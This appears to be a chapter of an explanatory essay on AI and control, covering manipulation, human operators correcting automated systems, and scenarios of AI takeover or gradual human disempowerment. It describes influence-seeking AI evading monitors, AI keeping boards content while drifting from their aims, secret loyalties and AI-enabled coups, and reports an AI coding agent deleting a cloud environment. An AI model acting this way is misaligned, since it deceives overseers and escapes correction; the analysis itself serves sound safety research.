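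This could have failed in the way the Lucas critique describes, because the imitation players had learned from people under older rules, and real people might have behaved differently under the AI's rule. Any difference was evidently too small to spoil the result. But the real players were strangers in a short game with small stakes. Unlike taxpayers and traders, they couldn't leave for another pool, organise against the manager or spend several years learning its weak points.

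In an earlier experiment, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues trained an AI to design a redistribution rule, with the goal of winning the players' votes. Its rule reduced initial differences in wealth, penalised free riders and won a majority against rules that people had designed.

A controller that can't set the rules might still change who takes part. In *Evolution Management in a Complex Adaptive System*, Smith and Johnson simulated a population of agents who repeatedly choose between two actions, such as buying and selling. Each agent has two fixed strategies and uses whichever would have done better recently. The agents' combined choices push a running total, such as a price, up or down. Smith and Johnson forecast the range of paths this total could take. When the forecast paths headed towards a range they considered dangerous, they made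 a small change to the mix of agents, which steered the total away from it. They needed to know how many agents held each pair of strategies, but not which pair any particular agent held.

The added agents worked best when many of them had two identical strategies, so they couldn't adapt, and when their strategies favored the same choice. A simpler example shows why a few agents that never adapt can matter. Suppose 100 traders each buy or sell one share at random in every round, and five more always sell one share. In one round, the random trades typically move the total by about 10 shares in either direction, which hides the five sales. Over 100 rounds, the random trades mostly cancel and typically move the total by about 100 shares, while the five constant sellers have sold 500.

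Smith and Johnson suggest that a regulator could steer an exchange rate this way without spending huge sums. In a real market, though, other traders would look for the pattern. If they realised that five participants would sell at any price, they could buy whenever the selling pushed the price too low, which would undo the effect at the regulator's expense. The simulated agents react to past results, but they can't invent a new strategy to exploit the newcomers. The method is more plausible where participants can't tell who is steering, or have no reason to care.

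### Whether chaos in the brain protects people

Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain could set a more basic limit on manipulation. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but it isn't known how much this affects the brain as a whole. If chaos makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, even a superintelligence might struggle to control a person precisely over the long term.

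That may be right about precise control of one person, but many controllers, such as election campaigns, need only a predictable population. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If 10,000 similar opponents each had such a conversation and responded independently, between about 4,700 and 4,900 would usually change sides, even if nobody could predict which ones.

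A manipulator who stays in contact also doesn't need a long forecast, just as the controller of the logistic map didn't. Opinions don't seem to behave like the chaotic examples. A 14-minute conversation still had some effect on people's political views after ten months, which would not have happened if small disturbances in the brain quickly scrambled those views.

One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay found the argument mildly reassuring, reasoning that if chaos forces a manipulator to keep intervening, a retreat into nature would be enough to clear the manipulator's influence from someone's mind. Time away probably does help, since most of the AI's effect in the persuasion experiments faded within months. But someone who returned to the same social media account would still see posts from the accounts they had followed while using the algorithmic feed.

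Chaos is a more serious obstacle to a plan that depends on one official signing a document on a particular afternoon next year. But an AI system could look for a plan that doesn't depend on one person. If any of 100 officials could sign, and each had an independent 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree would be over 99%.

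## People as the occasional correctors

When the AI manager of Andon Market lost track of its own attendance policy, people at Andon Labs prompted it to check. During the Bun project, one engineer watched for patterns in the mistakes of up to 64 AI agents. In both cases an AI system ran the process and people corrected the AI, much as the greenhouse's outer controller corrected the thermostat. This lets people stay in charge without doing most of the work, but only if their corrections succeed.

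### What a correction needs

To correct an AI system, a person must be able to see the problem and diagnose it correctly. They also need enough time, an action that works, and another way to keep the service running. A legal duty to oversee the system does not by itself provide any of these. A hypothetical fault on a power grid shows how each can fail.

An AI runs a substation whose transformer supplies a town. It keeps the transformer's oil at 80°C by changing the speed of the cooling fans. Dust is slowly clogging the radiators, so the AI has to raise the fan speed by two percentage points a day, from 50% of full speed at the start to 100% on day 25. On the next hot evening, the oil warms by half a degree a minute. An alarm sounds at 95°C. At 110°C a protective switch disconnects the transformer, and the town loses power.

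The operator watches the oil temperature, which stays at 80°C for 25 days because the fans speed up as the fault gets worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it, so that people don't notice it until it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should also monitor variables for unusual movements. In this case, an alarm set at 80% of full fan speed would have sounded on day 15, ten days before the fans reached their limit.

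When the temperature alarm sounds, the cause could be poor cooling, a broken thermometer, too much demand or a mistake by the AI, and each calls for a different response. Someone who had been running the substation by hand would already know that the fans had been speeding up. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in by an alarm has to learn this during the emergency.

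The oil takes 30 minutes to warm from 95°C to 110°C. If the operator needs 3 minutes to respond, 20 to find the cause and 10 to move some of the load to another transformer, the correction comes 3 minutes too late. The longest safe wait between corrections has to allow for all of these delays. Bainbridge saw no role for a human response to failures that develop within seconds. She argued that a process that can fail this quickly needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

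The operator also needs an action that works. Taking over the fans would achieve nothing, because they are already at full speed. Moving load to a neighbouring transformer would help, unless the AI treats the change as a disturbance and moves the load back. The operator must therefore be able to lock the AI out of those switches.

If the neighbouring transformer has no spare capacity, the operator can protect the equipment only by cutting off customers, and may hesitate to do that over a possible false alarm. Switching off the AI wouldn't help, since the town needs electricity whoever runs the substation. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight is a much harder case because somebody or something has to keep flying it.

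A correction fails if any one of the five conditions fails. If each held in 90% of faults, independently of the others, about 59% of corrections would succeed. In practice the conditions probably tend to fail together, because a fault that nobody saw developing leaves less time and information for diagnosis.

### How many systems one person can supervise

An operator with a single substation would spend most days with nothing to do, so an employer will want each operator to supervise several. Researchers who study teams of people and robots call the number of robots one person can operate at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it as

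$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time} + \text{interaction time}}{\text{interaction time}}$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to set it right. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time. With a neglect time of 55 minutes and an interaction time of 5, each robot takes up 5 minutes of every hour, so one operator can handle at most 60/5 = 12 robots, a number called the fan-out.

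The calculation assumes that the robots take turns needing help. If both times vary randomly around those averages (following exponential distributions), robots sometimes queue. With 12 robots, the average wait for the operator is about 11 minutes. With six, it is about 3 minutes, but the operator is idle about half the time. An employer who treats idle time as waste will therefore tend to remove the spare capacity that makes quick corrections possible.

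Simultaneous faults are worse because a single operator has to fix them one at a time. If a heatwave sets off alarms at 12 substations together and each fault takes 5 minutes to fix, the operator reaches the last one after 55 minutes. If transformers disconnect after 30 minutes, the operator can save only six, or only one if the fault is unfamiliar and takes 20 minutes to fix. Simultaneous faults are more likely when AI systems share a model, since one flawed update could cause the same mistake at every site on the same evening.

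Greater autonomy doesn't always raise the fan-out. An AI agent might work alone for eight hours and then hand over a result that takes two hours to check, which gives a fan-out of (8 + 2)/2 = 5. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. The robot might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its user would be worse off.

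They also expect the effort per robot to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, describes how to measure the number of robots a person can operate and then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort. *Fan-Out Revisited*, by Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), proposes a model that they report is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. The simple formula's result is best treated as an upper limit on the number of robots a person can operate on an ordinary day.

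### The ironies of automation

Both the five conditions and the fan-out formula take the operator's skill as given. Bainbridge argued that automation erodes it. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can and leave operators the rest. The remaining work is therefore rare and difficult, and operators no longer get the routine practice that would prepare them for it.

Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing around the target, as the hasty greenhouse controller did. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner after taking over. It is then hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the operator's own corrections.

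Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

Monitoring is also hard to do well. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.

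Even an attentive person monitoring a computer may be unable to judge its decisions. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. People can only ask whether the results seem acceptable, and this problem gets worse as AI improves.

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, but operators can use them to practise general strategies for solving problems. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to deal with faults.

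Modern AI could ease some of these problems. It could generate realistic faults for operators to practise on, or summarise a month of fan speeds in a sentence. But an operator who relies on the AI's summary to diagnose the AI's own mistake has no independent check on that summary. A separate program that reads the sensors directly would be safer.

### Evidence of lost skill

Some of the best recent evidence on whether people lose skill when they rely on AI comes from doctors who use it to find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that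 can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI into routine practice, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

That is six fewer detections per 100 procedures, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. A decline of this size would matter to patients. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed between the two periods.

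Learning with AI may affect people's skills differently from switching to it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so it is weak evidence that using AI does not always erode skill. The effect may depend on whether the AI gives people feedback on their own judgement or replaces it.

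### Human review at a software company

Researchers can count the human checks on code at software companies. A developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month.

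| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages and the volumes refer to the same periods, the number of pull requests with a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

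This could be because reviewers relied too much on the AI's work, or because they saved their comments for the changes that needed them. The quality measures don't show which explanation is right. The share of pull requests that undo earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such measures miss some defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The measures also don't show whether the company's engineers still know the code well enough to diagnose a serious fault.

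The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits and had many new projects, so reviewers elsewhere may be under less pressure. Still, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, suggests that AI reviewers don't remove that pressure, even though interviews indicated that teams may adopt them because they have too much to review. Of the respondents, 89% said they check whether the AI's comments on pull requests are valid. This is evidence against blind trust, though people may overstate how carefully they check, and checking takes time.

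AI agents also still need help while they work. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. The amount of supervision this implies depends on how long each intervention took. If a six-hour task needs five minutes of help, the fan-out formula gives 72 agents per person, but if it needs an hour, only six. The figure excludes failed tasks, including any where help came too late.

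### Losing control without an AI gaining it

People often picture loss of control as an AI system escaping its operators or seizing power. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start instead from what people are trying to achieve. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. It has four requirements:

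- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough variety, in Ashby's sense, to deal with disturbances.
- The people and machines they depend on must have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

An AI can undermine any of these without wanting power or gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues describe courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake papers. A judge or editor who could handle any one fake may be unable to handle thousands, just as an operator who can fix one substation can't fix 12 at once. The courts become less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI gains the ability to choose the verdicts. Chin and colleagues also cite an incident in December 2025 in which an AI coding agent deleted and rebuilt the environment of an Amazon cloud service, causing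 an outage of more than 13 hours.

The definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control. Chin and colleagues accept that such losses are often harmless and have happened for a long time, so showing that AI causes them falls far short of showing that it could cause a catastrophe. But the broad definition also covers failures that a narrower one misses. For example, an AI could obey every command to shut down while its operators no longer know which commands to give, or no longer have a service to fall back on.

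### Limits and monitors instead of approvals

Chin and colleagues also point out that a delivery company can get its parcels delivered without controlling how each driver steers. If one truck breaks down, the company sends another. This supports a more hopeful conclusion, that people might keep control of the outcomes they care about without approving each of an AI's actions, provided they limit what it may do and use automatic monitors to catch problems.

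Suppose an AI agent can spend at most $200 an hour, and a program freezes its account within three hours if its purchases look suspicious. The agent can then waste at most $600, even though nobody approves its purchases. If a person checked the account once a week instead, it could waste up to $33,600. The spending limit and the program provide most of the protection, leaving people to set the limit and investigate when the account freezes.

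These protections, like the interlocks at the Fadhili gas plant, cover only harms that people anticipated. A spending limit wouldn't have stopped the AI shopkeeper from signing an illegal contract for onions. The monitor may also miss mistakes if it shares the agent's blind spots. If checks happen at fixed times, an AI could exploit the gaps between them, as the thermostat did when it let the greenhouse cool between readings, so monitoring should be continuous or unpredictable.

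Tight limits also leave an AI with fewer ways to respond to disturbances. Never letting it move more than 5% of a grid's load prevents it from causing a large surge, but also from responding fully when a power station fails. Somebody has to be able to raise the limit quickly in an emergency, so the grid still needs a skilled person with enough time.

Limits and monitors reduce how often people have to make corrections, but some people must still be able to make them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An organisation can test whether it still has a replacement for the AI by running the service without it for a day. The service would probably run worse that day,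 but the operators would get the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed, and the organisation would discover any missing fallback before an emergency.

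## How indirect control could lead to catastrophe

An organisation that can still run its service without AI can reverse a bad decision to delegate. In the worst scenarios, a whole society permanently loses that ability. Researchers have described four main routes to this outcome. In three of them, nobody plans the outcome. Firms, voters and governments make individually reasonable choices, and the results push everyone to make more choices of the same kind. In the fourth, an AI system or a small group of people steers events on purpose.

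All four routes depend on feedback. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that an AI system that can't adjust to its own results is less of a threat, because a person has to improve it and can ask whether the results are good. Commenters replied that factories have used closed-loop controllers with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with limits on how far and how fast the controllers may change a setting. Feedback seems safe enough while someone outside the loop can set such limits, so the question for each route is how society could lose that ability.

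*The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* drew criticism, and its author then agreed that disempowerment needed a clearer explanation. One workable definition is that people are disempowered when they could no longer change an outcome even if most of them agreed to.

### Drift towards what people can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the first route in *What failure looks like* (2019). Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try different messages, see which ones work and improve by trial and error. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can score the advice next week. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between these two kinds of task. His argument has roughly four premises:

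1. AI makes measurable goals much easier to reach. A program can try thousands of messages, prices or schedules and keep whichever raises the score. Recommenders and persuasive chatbots already do this on a limited scale.

2. The measures that organisations use only partly match what people want, and the gap grows as programs get better at raising the score. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. Better patrols cut crime to 800, so reports fall from 500 to 400. If the police then make reporting so tedious that only a quarter of victims bother, reports fall to 200. The official figure is down by 60% and crime by 20%. A program that learned only from the official figure would count the tedious form as its greatest success.

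3. People eventually lose the ability to repair the measures. This is the premise to doubt, because organisations have always used flawed measures, and journalists, courts and voters often force them to change. In the example, an anonymous survey of victims would expose the trick. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* asks why anyone should consider the scenario likely enough to worry about, though its writer doesn't regard any of the objections as decisive.

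Christiano accepts that repairs will work for a while, but he argues that the system will become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they will use AI for the repairs as well. Those repairs may have the same defect as the system they are meant to fix. For example, an AI that designs better crime statistics also learns from a score, such as how safe residents say they feel, and it may find ways to make residents feel safe without making them safer.

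4. By the time people agree that something is wrong, nobody can withdraw. A company that stops using its best system loses customers, and a country that restricts such systems falls behind its rivals. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that society would have handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees. It would have no replacement for them, and most of those doing the work would not want people to take it back.

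A system that raises its score earns its owner more money and approval, which the owner uses to get a stronger system, and the cycle repeats. In Christiano's scenario, investors might still own the companies and try to use their profits to do good, but their advisers merely persuade them that they are succeeding. He expected no clear moment of failure. People would be getting richer, and they could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

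The examples of bank deposits under Goodhart's law and political feeds on X are evidence for the first two premises. The third is a guess about how quickly complexity will outgrow human judgement. The survey of victims suggests that keeping some measurements that nobody's pay or training depends on could slow that process. The fourth premise describes a situation that no society has yet reached.

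### A network of automated firms

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the researcher Andrew Critch describes a scenario centred on competition between companies. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work, and firms without it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another faster and faster and form what Critch calls a "production web", which eventually needs nothing from outside. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. Human boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. In the end, the web uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, water and oxygen.

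Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of becoming obsolete, and the ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Stopping or correcting one company would similarly have little effect on the production web.

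The argument needs these premises:

1. Firms that let AI make their decisions outgrow firms that don't. One reviewer of Critch's essay objected that he assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist.

But a minority of firms would be enough if their advantage lasted. Suppose they begin with 5% of output and grow by 30% a year while the others grow by 10%. They would reach half of all output in about 18 years even if no cautious firm changed its policy, though that would also give governments a long time to notice. The evidence for such an advantage is mixed. AI agents greatly sped up the porting of Bun, but Andon Market is losing money.

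2. The automated firms come to supply one another. A mine sells ore to a robot maker, which sells machines to a builder, which builds another mine. Each sale pays for the next round, and no household has to buy anything. Nobody needs to design this loop, since, as *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out, two open-loop systems can form a closed one when somebody connects them. This premise is almost entirely extrapolation. In 2026 even the agents that ran a small office shop needed people to restock it.

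3. The owners can't stop their own firms. Christiano, whose scenario this one resembles, attacked this premise in a long debate with Critch. If a firm's AI really does what its shareholders want, it can compete as hard as any other and still hand over the proceeds. It can also warn the board about where things are heading.

Christiano added that looking after people costs a firm little. He estimated that if most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests 95%, that one owner's share of wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return, the fall is only about 31%.

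Critch replied that the danger comes earlier, through the board's own instructions. Meetings with its AI take time, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board wishes the others would slow down, but none dares to slow down first. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board wants is a standard case of misalignment, where an AI's goals differ from those its developers or users intended.

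4. Governments can't stop the web either. Another critic doubted this because a few large states have legal and physical power over the main AI companies. Those states would have a strong motive to prevent their own destruction, and so far they have avoided nuclear war. In Critch's version, no single step is alarming enough to make them act together, and countries with looser rules boom while stricter ones relax their rules or decline. By the time they want a shutdown, it would mean fighting both the companies and everyone who depends on them.

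Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about how competition affects a well-behaved AI, and less about competition itself. If firms can build systems that reliably warn them and obey them, the third premise looks weak, because the boards would at least know what bargain they needed to make. But people do drop checks under pressure. At the software company in the previous section, many more changes went through without human review. This is evidence that oversight can shrink without any AI pushing for it, but a board losing control of its company would be a far more extreme outcome.

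In the debate, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing societies would give up control in this way, leading to human extinction this century. He put the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3% at most. These were his personal judgements in 2021, not results from a model or data set.

Military competition could complete a similar loop much faster. In Critch's "flash war", two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons and promise total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version, retaliation is automatic. In another, people read the warning first but retaliate anyway because those are their instructions. Human review adds little protection if the reviewer has no independent information and no authority to wait.

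### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues extended the argument from firms to states and culture. They called the process gradual disempowerment, and argued that small improvements in AI could cause it even if no system seeks power. Their central claim is about why institutions treat people well.

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Duvenaud argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because educated citizens with political rights made for stronger armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said.

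States also care for people they don't need, such as those too ill ever to work, though this may be because they need those people's relatives, who vote, work and pay taxes. But the history can be read in other ways. Industrialisation also brought cities, newspapers and trade unions, any of which could have helped democracy develop, and the Soviet Union industrialised without becoming democratic.

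2. AI will compete with people in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Economists would answer that people can always find something to sell, because even a much better producer gains by concentrating on what it does best. Duvenaud's reply is that involving people has costs of its own. If somebody's work is worth $10 an hour to an automated factory, but waiting for them and checking for mistakes costs $15, the factory is better off without them.

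3. As institutions need people less, people lose the means to make demands. If workers' wages and spending provide 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike is an emergency. If they provide 5%, the government can wait. It then has more reason to write its rules for the automated firms that pay the other 95%, and those firms grow further. Investors may also stop funding universities if machines offer a better return than educated people do, which would make people less useful still.

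Critics propose that people could live on shares in the automated firms or on taxes from them. That would work as long as the law protected this income, but the law would depend on officials, police and soldiers who no longer relied much on the shareholders. Norway is an encouraging case because it was a democracy before it found oil and continues to serve its citizens despite its large oil revenue. But it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

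4. In the end nobody is in charge, including the rich and powerful. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) finds little argument for this step. It accepts that AI could concentrate power in the hands of some business owners, executives and officials. But if AI systems do as they are told, a few dozen people would control the leading companies and states, and it asks why they would compete so fiercely, or let their culture drift so far, that they lost power too. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* likewise thought it more likely that power would pass to some group of people, or to plainly misaligned AI, than that everyone would lose it.

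Another critic imagined two groups that start with equal resources. One tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives the same order but adds that its people must stay in charge. If alignment works, the extra condition puts the second group at almost no disadvantage, because its AI can pursue power in the same way and let its people decide later how to use it.

Defenders of the paper reply that knowing about a danger doesn't always give people the will to stop. The heads of some AI companies continue to build systems they consider extremely dangerous, arguing that somebody else would otherwise build them. An honest AI might also tell its owners that they needed to reform their whole government, which could be true but useless to any one of them.

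The critics seem to have the stronger argument about the fourth premise, at least if alignment works well. Even if that premise is false, the outcome could still be terrible for almost everybody, because a few dozen people would hold power over billions who couldn't resist. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who ends up in control. Duvenaud's personal estimate is a 70–80% chance that the world loses most of what people value by 2100.

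Of the remaining steps, the third is the most important and the hardest to test. Some writers speak of an "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse of countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. The comparison is only partial, because even the richest oil states have needed people to run them.

### Deliberate steering

The second half of *What failure looks like* adds AI systems that want influence for themselves. People could use AI to the same end. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that possibility in a 2025 report on what they called AI-enabled coups. They were concerned that leaders could fill institutions with AI systems loyal to them personally, that developers could build secret loyalties into systems other people rely on, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Both versions share a structure:

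1. Somebody or something wants power. For people this needs no argument, since history is full of coups. For AI systems it is contested. Christiano reasoned that training selects whatever behaviour scores well, and that a capable system seeking influence would score well because good results win it more responsibility. He said that he didn't know how often training would produce such systems.

Training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to want roughly the right things before it was clever enough to use good behaviour as a strategy. Christiano himself raised this objection. He answered that if the system's goal were still slightly wrong when it became that clever, making it a little keener on influence would raise its score as much as making its goal a little better, so training would not favour the better goal. That seems possible, but the argument concerns what training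 could do and gives little evidence about what it usually does.

2. The controller gains a position in many institutions by being useful. An AI system might earn money, give sensible policy advice and perform well in every test. A human plotter has a different problem. Most coups need soldiers, clerks and engineers who go along with them, and many have failed because such people refused. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed one leader, far fewer people would be in a position to refuse. Obedient machines could supply the variety that, as Ashby observed, one ruler lacks.

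3. Monitoring fails. Christiano calls the efforts to find and remove influence-seeking systems "immune systems", and argues that they work only while the monitor understands something that the system being monitored doesn't. When people fall behind, they have to automate the monitoring, and the automated monitors might turn out to seek influence too.

However, a monitor doesn't have to be cleverer than everyone it watches. Banks catch dishonest traders who are brighter than their auditors by keeping separate records and requiring two signatures. Several independent AI monitors could work similarly, since a conspiracy would fail if one of them reported it. Making them independent is difficult because monitors built from the same model could share a blind spot, as the AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive did. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says that people would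 have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into each deployment. Employers who want to save on labour will tend to deploy more systems and put less human work into each.

4. When the aim becomes obvious, it is too late to reverse. Christiano describes a violent ending and a quiet one. In the first, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack upsets some automated systems. Their failures spread to others, and people can no longer run essential services by hand. In the second, military leaders give an order and find that nothing happens. They try to respond, but the response has to go through the same systems.

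Indirect methods have some advantages over an open seizure of power. They take fewer resources, because the institution's own staff do nearly all the work, at the institution's expense, and the controller only has to change a few decisions. They are also deniable. If an AI adviser favours one group, the cause might be a plot, a flaw in its training or a bad measure of success, and Christiano notes that there is no clean line between a system whose measure has failed and one that isn't pursuing the measure at all. Investigators could spend months trying to identify the cause, and the delay helps the controller. If its influence doubles every six months, an extra year before anyone responds leaves four times as much influence to undo.

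These advantages come with drawbacks. A controller that works through many intermediaries is limited by their mistakes and private aims, so it may only influence events that an open coup would let it control. A human plotter who stays hidden also can't give public orders or claim an office. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI-enabled coups are more worrying than a slow concentration of wealth because they would concentrate power further. The most dangerous plan might therefore be years of quiet influence followed by a brief, open seizure of power, although the seizure would at least let everyone see whom to oppose.

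### Rivals, traces and long tasks

One objection to more than one of these routes is that a controller has rivals. Anyone who tries to steer a country will meet parties, companies, courts and foreign states that want something else, and many of them will have AI of their own. As with the logistic map, a rival can spoil a correction simply by reversing it. This is a good reason to doubt that one hidden system could steer the whole world for years. However, rivals offer much less protection when one group has exclusive access to the best systems than when several actors have AI of similar strength.

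Rivalry keeps the production web going rather than helping to stop it. Two firms competing for the same customers both have to automate, and so do two armies that fear each other. People need an agreement among rivals instead. Critch thinks this may sometimes be easier than it sounds. For example, it can be harder to persuade one friend to skip a restaurant than to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else, since nobody wants to be the one who leaves.

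A deliberate controller also needs lasting access, and its repeated interventions leave a statistical trace. Suppose officials approve half of all applications when they work alone and 52% when an AI advises them. An auditor would need about 5,600 decisions to distinguish that difference from chance at three standard errors. If the AI pushed approvals up to 60%, about 225 decisions would be enough. Auditors therefore have plenty of data when a controller affects many decisions, even if each push is small. But they also need to know what officials would have decided without the AI. They may have no such comparison once every office uses it, which is a reason to keep some offices or some randomly chosen cases without it.

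This objection also has little force against the three unplanned routes. Their traces are visible in figures such as the share of national income that goes to workers or the amount of code that nobody reads, but people would keep granting access because they wanted the service. Ending access also doesn't always undo the result. A law stays in effect after its author has gone, and a company that dismissed its engineers five years ago can't get their skills back by switching off a program.

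The last general objection is that present AI systems are bad at long tasks. The agent that ran the San Francisco shop forgot its own attendance policy, so it is hard to picture a similar agent following a secret plan for a decade. This weakness is strong evidence against two of the scenarios happening in 2026, because a production web needs firms that can run for years without human repairs, and a misaligned AI would need to keep a consistent aim across many institutions.

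People planning a coup can supply the long-term plan themselves and use AI for shorter tasks. Drift towards measurable goals needs no long-term plan. A recommender only has to choose the next post, and a pricing program the next price, while the companies that own them decide each year to use them more. Gradual disempowerment could happen in part without long-term planning by AI, which could replace many workers one short task at a time, though probably not the people who organise the work. The objection also holds only while AI remains weak at long-term planning, and developers are trying hard to fix that.

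The scenarios therefore differ in how much evidence supports them. Drift has the most, because flawed measures and their side effects are already common, although nobody has seen a society lose the power to correct them. Human coups have a long record, but an AI workforce that wouldn't refuse orders would be new. Gradual disempowerment rests on a plausible account of history and a prediction about what would happen if that history reversed. The production web and the misaligned steerer are mostly extrapolated from current systems, which still need a great deal of help, to systems that would need none.

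## Who sets the targets and who can override them

In all four scenarios, people can no longer change a controller's goals or can no longer stop it. These are separate powers, and different people may hold them. For example, a night-shift operator may be able to shut down a grid controller but have no say in whether it favours cheap or reliable power, while the minister who made that choice may not know how to shut it down.

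### Six powers over one storm

Control includes at least six powers: choosing the target, choosing what to measure, setting limits, seeing the records, overriding single actions and switching the controller off. To see how they differ, suppose a national weather agency runs an AI system, built by a private company, that can steer hurricanes (nobody can do this yet). A storm is heading for a rich northern coast with good shelters. The agency could leave it alone, push it towards a poorer southern coast, or try to push it out to sea, which works half the time and otherwise changes nothing.

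| Option | Expected damage ($ billion) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the storm alone | 30 | 40 |
| Push it south | 6 | 300 |
| Push it out to sea | 15 | 20 |

With a target such as "do as little harm as possible", the AI's choice depends on how it measures harm. It sends the storm south if it measures harm in dollars and out to sea if it counts deaths. Whoever chose the measure therefore decided where the storm would go, perhaps months earlier and without thinking about the southern coast.

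A limit can matter more than either measure. If the AI is never allowed to raise the expected deaths on any coast, it can't push the storm south, and the best remaining option on both measures is to push the storm out to sea. So people who disagree about the target may still be able to agree on a limit.

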